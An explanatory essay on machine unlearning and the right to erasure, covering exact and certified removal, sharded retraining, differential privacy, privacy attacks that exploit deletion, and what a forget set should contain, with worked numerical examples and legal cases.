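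**Learning from a text is different from keeping a copy of it.** Nobody asks a person who returns a library book to unlearn what they read. If a model learns from text in a similar way, it seems odd to demand that its developer remove what it learned.

Aslam and colleagues reply with the principle that "ought" implies "can". Nobody can demand that a friend completely forget an embarrassing evening, because human memory does not allow it. A developer can retrain a model, so it may be reasonable to demand of a company what would be unreasonable to demand of a person. They point to Stability AI, which removed explicit images from its training data and trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 from scratch, yet kept the work of artists who had asked for its removal. The example shows that retraining was possible, but it is weaker evidence that a developer could retrain for every request, since the company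 made one bulk change for a new version. And although a developer that can retrain cannot use impossibility as an excuse, the case for requiring it to retrain still needs a separate reason.

Basu's work suggests a more direct reply, that human readers do sometimes have a duty to forget, or at least to try. People have some indirect control over their memories, for instance by not dwelling on them. Scale also matters, because one reader passes on what they remember to a few acquaintances, while a company can copy a model and offer it to millions of users.

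The analogy does support the narrower conclusion that developers should remove what a model could reveal about a person but may keep the general skill it learned. A doctor who has treated hundreds of patients gets better at recognising a disease. A patient who changes doctors expects the old one to keep the case confidential, but not to become worse at diagnosis. Someone who believes people should have full control over their data would have to explain why the company's case is different from the doctor's, perhaps because the company sells the skill or never had permission to use the data.

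**Removal can make a model less accurate for other people.** A model trained on less data will usually be somewhat less accurate, and the loss may be greater for some groups than for others. *Delete My Account* (2023) examines this risk by deleting different percentages of the records in scenarios where people's likelihood of requesting erasure depends on their demographic and socioeconomic characteristics.

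A simple calculation shows why such differences matter. Take a hospital with records on 9,000 patients from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority. If 3% of the majority and 30% of the minority ask for erasure, 8,730 and 700 records remain. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so it grows by these factors:

- majority: √(9,000 ÷ 8,730) ≈ 1.015, or 1.5% more error;
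- minority: √(1,000 ÷ 700) ≈ 1.195, or about 20% more error.

The minority patients who left their data in would bear most of the cost of other people's requests.

Much of this loss, however, comes from deleting the records themselves. Once the hospital has deleted the 570 records, it can't train its next model on them, whatever the law says about the current one. Extending erasure to learned influence only makes the loss happen sooner. People who refuse consent at the outset leave the same gap, and hardly anyone thinks they owe the hospital their data. The hospital could also try to recruit more minority patients.

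Extending erasure to learned influence does have one drawback of its own. Aslam and colleagues note that aggressive unlearning often makes a model worse at unrelated tasks, which harms other users. Retraining the model would avoid this harm, so a developer would have to weigh the damage from unlearning against the cost of retraining.

**Powerful people could have facts removed from models.** Aslam and colleagues, citing Chen's 2025 article on "digital amnesia", warn that governments, companies or politicians could use unlearning to shape the information AI systems give, for political or commercial ends. The danger grows as more people get their information from chatbots. A user cannot easily tell that a minister's fraud conviction has been removed from a model, whereas a reader may notice a page missing from an archive.

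The law's exception for freedom of expression is a partial answer. Basu's duty to forget also gives way to the public interest, for example when a whistleblower reveals misconduct, and Basu allows that some crimes should stay on record, even crimes people committed when young. But someone has to apply these limits, and a developer that receives a lawyer's letter may find it cheaper to comply than to defend a fact it has no particular interest in. Higa, Bedikian and Costa (2025), in *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead*, expect the opposite problem, that AI companies will cite free expression and the public interest to refuse people who have a good claim.

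The objection applies to removing facts by any method. A filter that blocks every question about the conviction would suit the minister just as well and cost less, although a court could more easily have it lifted. The objection has little force against removing influence that conveys no fact about anyone. If the minister's holiday photographs helped to train a face recogniser, removing their influence would hide nothing that voters need to know.

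### A child's height and a commercial face recogniser

The child's record is about as harmless as personal data can be. Suppose the parents agreed to its use but later withdrew their consent, and the developer had fitted the formula to a thousand children, including this one, by minimising the squared errors. If the child is of about average age for the group and 4 cm taller than the formula predicts, refitting it without the record would lower the prediction for that age by roughly 4 ÷ 1,000 cm, or 0.04 mm.

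There is nothing to disclose, and no old information is holding the child back. The developer had permission, so it made no wrongful gain. Only the argument from control is left, and it depends on the disputed claim that running the formula still counts as using the record. Even someone who accepts that claim might decide based on cost. Refitting this formula takes a fraction of a second, so the developer may as well do it, but retraining a large language model for an equally small effect would cost millions. Hutson and colleagues accept this kind of trade-off because they want the remedy to match the seriousness of the harm or the unlawful use.

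In January 2021, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, settled allegations by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, that it had deceived its users. According to the complaint, Everalbum said it would apply face recognition only to the content of users who activated it, but for most users it was on by default and they could not turn it off. Between September 2017 and August 2019, the company combined millions of faces from users' photographs with public datasets to develop its face recognition technology. It also kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, reports that the company sold the technology to businesses under the name Ever AI and later Paravision.

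The risk of disclosure gives the users little reason to demand a change to the recogniser. The business customers never received the users' photographs, and a recogniser returns matches, not pictures. Researchers have reconstructed recognisable faces from such a system, so there is some risk, but disclosure was hardly the main complaint. Letting go of the past is no more relevant, because the recogniser contains no account of anyone's past. Removing a user's pictures would not even stop the software from recognising that user in a new photograph, since it learned to recognise faces from everyone's pictures.

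The arguments about control and gain both apply. Many users never gave valid permission, so for them the dispute over how withdrawal affects earlier processing does not arise. Wilf-Townsend infers that much of the recogniser's commercial value came from the users' photographs, since anyone could get the public datasets. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, compares keeping such a model to letting a company keep the gains from acting improperly. The FTC's settlement accordingly covered the models as well as the photographs.

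Individual erasure requests would have achieved far less. If one user in a hundred had asked, Everalbum could have completely removed the influence of those users' photographs and still had almost the same product to sell. Someone has to act for all the users at once to take away the company's gain. A regulator can do that, but Article 17 entitles each person only to the erasure of their own data.

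## Influence defined by comparison with a model never trained on the data

To tell whether Everalbum had removed a user's influence from its face recogniser, someone would need to know what the recogniser would have been like without that user's photographs. Computer scientists use this comparison to define removal. The influence of a forget set is gone when the model is as it would have been if the developer had never trained on those data.

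Four salaries are enough to show what the definition asks for. Suppose the employees of a small firm earn 20, 30, 40 and 110 thousand euros, and the firm has a very simple model that predicts the average for anyone it hires:

(20 + 30 + 40 + 110) ÷ 4 = 50

The best-paid employee leaves and asks for erasure. If the firm only deletes the 110 from its file, the model still predicts 50. A model never trained on the 110 would predict 90 ÷ 3 = 30. The record's influence is the difference of 20, and the firm has removed that influence once the model predicts 30.

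The firm can also get 30 without looking at the other three salaries, by calculating (4 × 50 − 110) ÷ 3. Subtraction works for an average because the order of the salaries makes no difference. It did not work for the height formula, because each correction depended on the ones before it.

### Why the definition compares probabilities

Training a modern model usually involves chance, so there is no single retrained model to compare with. The program starts from random parameters and shuffles the data into small batches, and processors working in parallel may finish in a different order each time. Stanford HAI's *A New Approach to the Data-Deletion Conundrum* (2021) quotes Zach Izzo, who was working on a fast deletion method at Stanford, as saying that retraining can give a completely different model "even if you delete zero people".

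But training on given data produces each possible model with a certain probability, and those probabilities can be compared. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) based their definition on this comparison in *Making AI Forget You*. They were responding to a problem at UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records on half a million people. It had emailed researchers that some participants no longer wanted their data used, but researchers had already trained thousands of models on the collection.

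In the notation of the EDPB's test for anonymity, *A*(*D*) is the model trained on all the data and *A*(*D′*) the retrained model. Let *M* be the procedure that removes the record's influence from the finished model. Removal is exact if

*M*(*A*(*D*)) and *A*(*D′*)

have the same probability distribution, so that every possible model is as likely to come out of removal as out of retraining.

Suppose training can produce only two models. With the person's record, it produces model 1 in 70% of runs and model 2 in 30%. Without the record, the figures are 40% and 60%. To remove the record's influence exactly, the developer should keep model 2 if it is the current model, and otherwise keep model 1 with a probability of 4/7 or switch to model 2. Model 1 then remains in 70% × 4/7 = 40% of cases. Switching to model 2 after every request would not remove the influence exactly, because retraining without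 the record would produce model 2 only 60% of the time.

Exact removal can therefore leave a model unchanged, so no one can tell from the finished model alone whether anything was removed. Ginart and colleagues used the fact that removal can leave a model unchanged in a method for clustering, which sorts records into groups around averages. Their method rounds the averages. If a firm has 1,000 salaries with an average of 50.2 and rounds it to 50, deleting a salary of 110 lowers the average to 50.14, which still rounds to 50. The firm checks whether the rounded figure would have been different without the deleted record, and retrains only if it would. Across six datasets, the paper's two clustering methods were on average more than 100 times faster than rerunning a standard algorithm after each deletion.

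The retrained model is still the usual target. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, try to approximate it using only a sample of the remaining data. In their view, unlearning done to correct a bias may leave the model dependent on the forget set, as long as the bias is gone, but unlearning done to protect privacy or copyright should make the model indistinguishable from one trained only on the remaining data.

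### What a deletion can reveal

Suppose the firm publishes its model's prediction, and an outsider sees it fall from 50 to 30. If the outsider knows that the firm had four employees and now has three, the missing salary is easy to work out:

4 × 50 − 3 × 30 = 110

Before the deletion, the outsider knew only an average. When the firm removed the record's influence exactly, it disclosed the record. If it had ignored the request and kept predicting 50, it would have revealed nothing more.

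*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that this also happens with real classifiers. The attacker can query a model before and after a deletion but cannot see inside it. The attacker uses similar data to train other models, deletes records from them, and trains another classifier from the results to recognise how deleting a record changes a model's answers about it. Unlike the outsider in the salary example, the attacker already has the record and wants to find out whether it was in the training data.

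In the main experiments, the developer retrained the model from scratch, so the removal was exact. For a decision tree trained on data about adults' incomes, the attack scored 0.882 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary membership inference attack, which uses only the original model, scored 0.497. The deletion therefore exposed people whose records the ordinary attack could not detect. But the first attack did barely better than guessing on a small neural network trained on the same income data (0.506) and on a simple network for recognising handwritten digits (0.511). Decision trees were especially vulnerable, probably because removing one record can change the structure of the tree.

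People who leave their data in may be at risk too. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports that access to both versions of a model makes it easier to tell who is still in the training data. The experiments cover only image classification.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* that attackers rarely have both the old and new versions of a model, because a company normally replaces the old one at once. That is reasonable for a model on a company's own servers, although a user may have saved its earlier answers, but not for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Zheng and colleagues also found that if the developer removed a whole category, the new model alone can reveal which one. They reconstructed a typical input for each category and identified the forgotten category from how the model classified these inputs. In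 a face recogniser that treats each employee as a category, this could reveal which employee had asked for erasure, though they tested the attacks on four standard image datasets and not on such a system.

Developers can reduce these risks. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, publishing only the predicted label, without the model's confidence, helped, but publishing the confidence for just the top label did not prevent the attack. A developer can also wait and handle several requests together. If the employees earning 40 and 110 leave the model at the same time, the average falls to 25, and the outsider learns only that the two salaries add up to 4 × 50 − 2 × 25 = 150. But waiting is hard to reconcile with a law that requires erasure "without undue delay".

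The retraining definition does not rule out any of these leaks, because it applies only to the new model and not to what people can learn by comparing it with the old one. Ginart and colleagues acknowledge that even a system that publishes its entire dataset could support deletion in their sense, since it could publish the dataset again without the deleted record.

### Exact removal by sharded training

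Retraining from scratch always satisfies the definition, so the difficulty is the cost. The best-known way to reduce it is sharded training, which *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) calls SISA. The developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts called shards and trains a separate model on each. The 20 models vote on every answer. Each record has influenced only one model, so after an erasure request the developer retrains only that one. If training on all the data costs €10 million, retraining one model costs about €500,000.

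The developer can reduce retraining further by dividing each shard into slices, adding them to the training one at a time, and storing a copy of the parameters before each new slice. Retraining can then start from the copy stored just before the slice containing the record was added.

The speedup shrinks quickly as requests accumulate, because they fall in different shards. If *n* requests arrive together and are spread at random over 20 shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ), or about 7 for 8 requests and 17 for 39. In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. For 39 requests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method was only 1.36 times faster. Accuracy fell by 19.45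 points, even though an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses.

Each model sees only a twentieth of the data, which lowers accuracy, especially on difficult tasks. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the drop in accuracy to about two percentage points by starting from a model already trained on other data. But sharding does not help erase the records of people in that other data.

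The method works best if each person's data are in one shard, but a large language model's training set may contain copies of the same web page in many shards. If 30 copies of the page with the dentist's telephone number are spread at random over 20 shards, a single erasure request will require the developer to retrain the models for about 16 of those shards. The developer also has to choose sharding before training starts, so it can't help with a model already trained without it.

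### Approximate and certified removal

Approximate unlearning starts from the existing model and adjusts its parameters to bring it close to a retrained one. One common approach estimates what retraining would have done. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, give the usual formula, in which *n* is the number of records, *x* the record to remove and *H* the Hessian, which measures how fast the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters change:

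new θ ≈ θ + (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(θ; *x*)

For the salary model, θ is the prediction and the loss is the squared error. At a prediction of 50, the gradient for the salary of 110 is 2 × (50 − 110) = −120, and *H* is 2. The formula gives 50 + ¼ × ½ × (−120) = 35 instead of the correct 30 because *H* still includes the removed record. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, use the total second derivative for the three remaining records, which is 6, and get 50 − 120 ÷ 6 = 30. Their version is exact for squared error but approximate for most other losses.

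The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is far too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters. Gradient ascent needs less computation. It reverses training by moving the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set. With a step size of 0.1, the salary model's prediction goes from 50 to 38 and then to 23.6, passing the correct value of 30 on the second step. It would keep falling for as long as the developer continued, because a worse prediction for the deleted salary is always possible. Xie and colleagues note that gradient ascent has no general guarantee of settling on an answer and can damage the model. Liu and colleagues also start from gradient ascent, but add a correction based on the remaining data to keep the model from forgetting too much.

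Even parameters very close to the retrained ones can reveal that a record was used in training. For example, a spam filter might have one parameter for every word, and a rare word might appear in only one person's emails. If the developer trains without those emails, the word's parameter stays at exactly zero. An approximate method might reduce it from 0.8 to 0.001, but any nonzero value shows that emails with that word were in the training data. Guo and colleagues use a similar example to argue that closeness is not enough.

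They propose certified removal instead, which limits how much the probabilities may differ. For every set *T* of possible models, both of these must hold:

P[*M*(*A*(*D*)) ∈ *T*] ≤ e^ε × P[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *T*] + δ

P[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *T*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*A*(*D*)) ∈ *T*] + δ

The probability of any outcome after removal may be at most e^ε times its probability after retraining, plus a small allowance δ, and the same limit applies with removal and retraining swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, removal is exact.

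*T* could be the set of models that complete the dentist's sentence with the right seven digits. A model trained without the page would have about a one in ten million chance of guessing them. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, certified removal allows a chance of at most 1.11 in ten million. Because the event is so rare, even a δ of one in 100,000 raises the permitted probability to about a hundred times that of a lucky guess.

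Guo and colleagues achieve the guarantee by adding random noise to the loss during the original training, enough to hide any error the removal step leaves behind. In the spam filter, every word's parameter would then be slightly off zero, so no one could infer anything from a value of 0.001. In the worst case the errors add up, so ten removals can leave ten times as much error to hide as one.

The proof covers linear models with well-behaved losses. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that the method reaches neural networks only by using a component trained either on public data, which the guarantee does not cover, or with strict privacy protection. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) relaxes the standard in another way, by allowing the guarantee to fail for a small proportion φ of the datasets a developer might have collected. None of these works provides a comparable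 guarantee for an ordinary large language model, and a developer who adjusts one without a proof is relying on tests.

### Whether differential privacy leaves anything to erase

The noise that Guo and colleagues use comes from differential privacy, a method of limiting in advance how much any one record can affect a result. Training is differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. This is the formula for certified removal (with δ = 0), except that there is no removal step. A developer who has trained this way could therefore argue as follows:

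1. A record's influence is gone if the model is within a factor of e^ε of a retrained one.
2. Differentially private training keeps every record within that factor from the start.
3. The developer has therefore complied with any request for erasure before receiving it, and need not do anything to the model.

Guo and colleagues accept that if training never memorised a record, "we need not worry about removing that data". Bourtoule and colleagues disagree because they take forgetting to mean that a record contributes nothing at all, and differential privacy only makes its contribution small. Setting ε = 0 would eliminate the contribution, but the model could then not learn from anyone's data.

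The argument's strength depends heavily on ε, and a developer could truthfully call a model differentially private whether ε is 0.1 or 8. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the dentist's page was in the training data, and then examines the model. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, and examining the model can raise that estimate to at most 52.5%. With ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981, and the estimate could rise to 99.97%.

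A large ε can still protect a secret that is hard to guess. Even with ε = 8, the chance that the model completes the telephone number correctly is at most 2,981 in ten million, or 0.03%. But the factor applies to a single record. If the training data contain a second copy of the page, the factor becomes 2,981 squared, or about 8.9 million, and the limit rises to 89%.

Smaller values of ε make results less accurate. A standard way to publish an average privately is to add random noise whose typical size is the most that one person could change the average, divided by ε. If salaries can be anything up to €200,000, one of four employees could change the average by €50,000, so ε = 0.1 requires noise of around €500,000, which makes the average useless. With 100,000 employees, one person can change it by only €2, and noise of around €20 is enough. Complex models are harder to protect than averages,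 and Guo and colleagues report that most differentially private models lose considerable accuracy even when ε is large.

Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, defend the argument on legal grounds. If differential privacy makes a model anonymous, the right to erasure doesn't apply to it, though they say it is still unsettled whether differential privacy does this. They also mention the opposing view of Thudi and colleagues that a definition of unlearning makes no sense if a developer can satisfy it by doing nothing. But doing nothing is sometimes right even under the exact definition, as in the example of the rounded average. The better objection is that a small influence is not the same as none, which matters more for some erasure requests than others. Someone worried about disclosure has little to fear from a model with ε = 0.1,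 but someone who withdrew consent because they did not want to help the company at all can still complain, even though their help made almost no difference.

The complaint becomes much stronger when many people make it together. For ten records at ε = 0.1, the factor is e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.72, and for a thousand it is so large that the guarantee is meaningless. If everyone in the training data asks for erasure, a retrained model would have nothing to learn from and would be worthless, while the differentially private model would work as well as before. Cohen and colleagues accept this result for individual requests, because the GDPR gives the right to individuals, but not as a defence against disgorgement, as in the Everalbum case.

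### Deletion as confidentiality and deletion as control

The retraining definition applies only to models, but an organisation that holds someone's data usually does other things with it too. Two proposals from cryptography extend the comparison from the model to the whole organisation.

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, compare two scenarios. In the real one, a person gives data to an organisation and later has it deleted. In the imaginary one, the person never contacts the organisation. Deletion succeeds if nobody could tell the two apart by examining the organisation's memory after the deletion and everything other people have received from it by then. Cohen and colleagues call this "deletion as confidentiality".

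Because the test includes what other people have seen, it detects the leak in the salary example. If the best-paid employee had never worked at the firm, the outsider would have seen a prediction of 30 throughout, instead of 50 followed by 30. The test also detects traces that a simple deletion leaves in a database, such as a gap exactly the size of the deleted file. But the test requires the organisation to keep everyone's data secret from the start, even the data of people who never ask for erasure, since nobody can make an outsider forget what they have seen. Garg and colleagues offer a weaker version for organisations that share data only with others who also delete on request.

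Cohen and colleagues object that this rules out any service whose purpose is to show people's data to others. They propose deletion as control, under which an organisation may use the data freely until the person asks for erasure. Afterwards, its memory must no longer depend on the data, except through what other people did in response to them. The test works roughly like this:

1. Record every message that other people actually sent to the organisation.
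2. Replay those messages to a copy of the organisation's system that never hears from the person who asked for erasure.
3. Check whether the copy could plausibly have ended up with the same memory as the real system, allowing for chance.

Suppose the dentist put the telephone number in a public online directory and later had the entry removed. Patients who looked it up still know the number, so the directory fails the test of confidentiality. It passes the test of control if the operator removes every trace of the entry from its systems. The operator may keep publishing a weekly count of how many people use the directory without correcting it for the dentist's entry, provided the count is differentially private in a suitably strict sense.

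The definitions give these verdicts on the cases so far:

| Case | Exact unlearning | Confidentiality | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm deletes the 110 but still predicts 50 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The firm publishes 50, then 30 after the request | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| A public directory removes the dentist's entry completely | Does not apply | Fails | Passes |
| A private storage service removes a customer's files completely | Does not apply | Passes | Passes |
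| A developer leaves a model with ε = 0.1 unchanged after one request | Fails | Passes approximately | Passes approximately |
| The developer leaves it unchanged after everyone has asked | Fails | No useful guarantee | Passes approximately for each person, but not for the group |

Control is closer to the GDPR than confidentiality is. Article 17(2) sets out what controllers must do about data they have already made public, which would make little sense if erasure required them never to have published it. Confidentiality better suits someone who wants erasure to prevent disclosure, but a promise of secrecy at the outset would be more useful to that person than a right to delete later.

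Control allows deleted data to come back through other people, a weakness that matters for language models. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, Bob reposts Alice's messages from a public message board under his own name. When Alice deletes her account, his copies stay because they count as his messages. Similarly, a user might ask a chatbot for the dentist's number and post the answer on a forum. The developer could then honour the dentist's request by retraining the model without the original page, but the model could still learn the number from the forum post.

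## What exactly should be removed: a record, a fact, a person or a pattern

The forum post that brought back the dentist's number was a different record from the page the developer had removed. The retraining definition assumes someone has already chosen the forget set, but a request to "remove my data" doesn't specify what should go into it.

Suppose a woman called Helen once wrote on a patients' forum that she has multiple sclerosis (MS), and now asks the developer of a language model to remove her data. She could mean four different things:

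- a record, which is one particular item in the training data, here her forum post;
- a fact, here that Helen has MS, wherever the training data state it;
- a person, which means everything the model can tell anyone about Helen, from her illness to her job;
- a pattern, which the model learned from many people's data and can apply to her, such as which symptoms suggest MS.

The developer could retrain the model without the data for any of these, and the model might still reveal that Helen is ill:

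| The developer removes | The model can still | What makes this possible |
|---|---|---|
| Helen's forum post | state that she has MS | a friend's blog post about running a marathon for her |
| every text that states she has MS | work it out from other things it knows about her | a list of speakers at a patients' conference, a colleague's remark about her infusions |
| every text that mentions Helen | suggest MS if a user describes her symptoms | medical texts and other patients' accounts |
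| everything about MS as well | suggest MS if the user also pastes in a medical article | the user's own prompt |

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives some support for the second row. It found that language models can infer information from hints scattered across their training documents. One model inferred that an unnamed city was Paris, and models trained only on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. A few stray remarks about Helen would give a model much less evidence than these models had.

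Even the boundaries of a single record can be unclear. Bogen and colleagues ask what a developer should delete when someone wants their photographs removed: only those that show the person alone, or also family pictures and pictures with the person in the background?

Removing a whole person is harder still. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that nobody can list in advance what a model has learned about someone, so the developer first has to construct a forget set. According to *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), many methods meant to remove a whole person still behave as if they were removing only the listed items. Oddly, then, removing Helen thoroughly requires a thorough file on her. The French data protection authority, CNIL, accepts a mild version of this in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), which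 says a developer may ask people for prompts they believe reveal their data.

Helen may not want everything removed. *FAME* (2025), a benchmark built around fictional actors, treats removing particular facts as a separate task, because someone may want only their contact details removed.

### Why retraining removes only records

Records are the easiest to remove because a developer can find them in the training data and delete them before training. Bogen and colleagues use "observed information" for what a developer shows the model during training, and "latent information" for what people can get out of the trained model although no training example contained it. For example, if a model learns from one text that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and from another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, it may infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia that day. They use "higher-order concepts"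 for more elaborate combinations, such as the idea of Spiderman or the ability to reason about mathematics, though they admit that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

No file in the training data contains the latent information, so the developer would have to guess which records give rise to it. Suppose a developer wants to stop an image generator from drawing Spiderman, so it deletes every copyrighted picture of him that it can find and retrains the model. The model may still learn the costume from photographs of people dressed as Spiderman at Halloween. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form might work, but the model would then be unable to draw much else.

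The same problem occurs in a real image generator, CommonCanvas, which was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain people's own photographs, some taken at places like Disney World. The model still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse when prompted with the name. If Disney asked a developer to remove its pictures and retrain a model, the result would in effect be a model like CommonCanvas.

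From such cases, Bogen and colleagues derive five mismatches between what people want from machine unlearning and what it does:

1. Suppressing an output does not remove training data. A chatbot may decline to name Helen's illness while its parameters still encode it.
2. Removing training data does not reliably suppress an output, as Spiderman and Mickey Mouse show.
3. A model is not the same as its outputs. Users add information in their prompts, so a model trained on nothing about Helen can still produce something about her.
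4. Outputs are not the same as the uses people make of them. An ordinary answer about how often patients receive a certain drug could help an employer guess why Helen is away twice a year.
5. Unlearning has unintended effects. Removing some facts can change how a model answers questions that seem unrelated.

They doubt that unlearning will ever bring about full legal compliance, and suspect that people often care mostly about outputs.

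The better the remaining data predict the information a developer wants to remove, the less retraining protects it, and the list does not show this difference. Bogen and colleagues include a telephone number among their examples because a model could generate a number that was not in its training data. But a lucky guess is so unlikely that retraining protects the dentist's number almost perfectly, provided the developer finds every copy. Retraining protects Spiderman's costume and Helen's illness much less, because the costume appears in many other pictures and the illness fits her symptoms.

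### Facts that follow from other facts

Sometimes the remaining data predict a removed fact with near certainty. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give the example of an invented family in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. A developer removes the fact that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. The model still contains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband, so anyone can deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child, assuming he is not her stepchild. Wu and colleagues use the term "deep unlearning" for removing a fact and also preventing this kind of deduction.

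To block the deduction, the developer has to remove one of the two supporting facts, and either will do. Larger families offer many more choices. In a test set of 100 fictitious people, more than half of the facts had at least six different minimal sets of facts that a developer could remove. Wu and colleagues tried four unlearning methods on four language models. When used to remove a single fact, the methods either left it deducible or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

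Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, repeated the exercise with newer models and the Harry Potter novels. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly. The paper takes the 100 facts with the most such chains of support, which makes the test a hard one, and compares three forget sets. One score measures how thoroughly unlearning broke the chains, from 0 to 1. Another gives the share of nearby facts on which the model's answers stayed the same. With one method on Google's Gemma 4, the results were:

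| Forget set | Chains broken | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| the 100 facts alone | 0.39 | 93% |
| the facts and all the support found for them | 1.00 | 20% |
| the facts and a small selection that cuts every chain found | 0.58 | 84% |

The damage was milder in another model, Qwen 3.5, which retained between 61% and 74% of nearby answers even with the largest forget set. A deduction of this kind is latent information in Bogen and colleagues' sense, so developers can target some latent information after all, but doing so damages nearby knowledge.

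Deep unlearning also requires removing more than the retraining definition does. If a developer retrained a model without the statement that Wyatt is Camila's child, the model would still learn that Xavier is Wyatt's father and that Camila married Xavier. Those facts concern Wyatt and Xavier as much as Camila, and neither of them has asked for a deletion. When a developer chooses which supporting fact to remove, it also chooses whose biographical information the model loses.

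### After Helen's post is gone

Suppose the developer has retrained the model without Helen's post, but a chatbot built on it still tells users that she has MS. The chatbot may have got this from a web search it ran in the background rather than from the model. CNIL warns that people can mistake the result of such a search for something the model contains.

If the model did learn it from the friend's blog, it is Helen's data as well as the friend's, though the developer might reply that it is the friend's. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003) summarises a very similar case, *Lindqvist*. Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish, put up web pages about herself and 18 colleagues. She mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working part-time. The court held that Lindqvist had processed data about the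 colleague's health, and that publishing it on the internet was not a purely personal activity. The case arose under the directive that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR defines personal data in essentially the same way.

The chatbot's answer is therefore a failure of erasure. The retraining worked, but the forget set was too small. The developer may have a good excuse if the friend used only a nickname and no search would have found the post. The friend's freedom of expression is a weaker excuse, because the post can stay on the blog even if the developer leaves it out of the training set.

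The case is different if the developer has removed every text about Helen and a user then types that Helen has blurred vision in one eye and a numb hand. The model suggests MS because it learned from medical texts, so by the EDPB's test the inference comes from the population, and the developer has nothing of Helen's left to remove. Deleting the medical texts would make the model useless to people, including Helen, who want to know what their own symptoms mean.

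The answer is still about her, and it can harm her even if it is wrong. Bogen and colleagues say that an operator can delete an inference the system has stored, like any other record, but that suppressing the output is more suitable when the system is merely able to make the inference. They also report that California's privacy regulators treat an inference as personal information when a business uses it to build a profile of someone.

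It is less clear who should be responsible for what a model infers from personal data in a prompt. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), an earlier version of the French guidance, made the user responsible. The 2026 version does not repeat this. The earlier position is reasonable for a curious neighbour who types in Helen's symptoms, but it would be hard to defend for a company that sells a tool for guessing the health of job applicants.

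What should be removed also depends on why Helen objects. If she objects that the developer used her post without consent, then inferences from data that other people gave willingly may not bother her, as Bogen and colleagues point out. But if she wants nobody to find out that she is ill, removing her post was only a small part of what she needed.

### Data that belong to a family

The friend's post was about two people, but readers could tell which sentence concerned Helen. DNA that siblings share can't be divided between them that way. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* raises the question of what should happen if one sibling consents to the use of genetic data and the other wants it deleted.

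Suppose Helen and her brother both gave their DNA to a research project, and both carry a rare variant that one person in 1,000 has. Helen has her record erased. Anyone who can still see her brother's result can estimate that she has about a 50% chance of carrying the variant, because one of their parents almost certainly had it and each child had a 50% chance of inheriting it. To bring that estimate back to 0.1%, the project would have to erase her brother's record too, even though he wants to take part. If they were identical twins, his record would reveal as much about her DNA as her own did.

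A model trained on the project's data also learns the link between the variant and a disease from thousands of strangers. Erasing both siblings' data would leave that link almost unchanged, and the model would still apply it to Helen as soon as someone entered her brother's result.

Stanford Law School concludes that individual control suits genetic data badly and calls for collective or family rights. But a family right needs a rule for disagreements. If every relative has a veto, Helen can end her brother's participation, and so can a cousin he has never met. If one relative's consent is enough, Helen's right gives her little control. A more workable compromise would keep her brother's record but forbid people to use it to draw conclusions about Helen. Stanford Law School comes close to this position, since it prefers governing AI memory to absolute erasure. However, Helen would still have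 to trust whoever holds the data, which erasure was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Beyond the first model

By the time Helen makes her request, other people may have built on the model. Many developers fine-tune an existing model, training it a little further on their own data. Fine-tuning begins with the old parameters, so much of what they encode carries over. According to CNIL's *Open source AI project*, if a model's training data contain personal data, a second model made from it probably contains them too, and so does a third made from the second. CNIL has built a tool called Genmod that traces the ancestors and descendants of models whose parameters anyone can download. CNIL's *AI* (2026) announced a new version in August. *Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks* (2024) notes that unlearning in one model requires unlearning in all its descendants.

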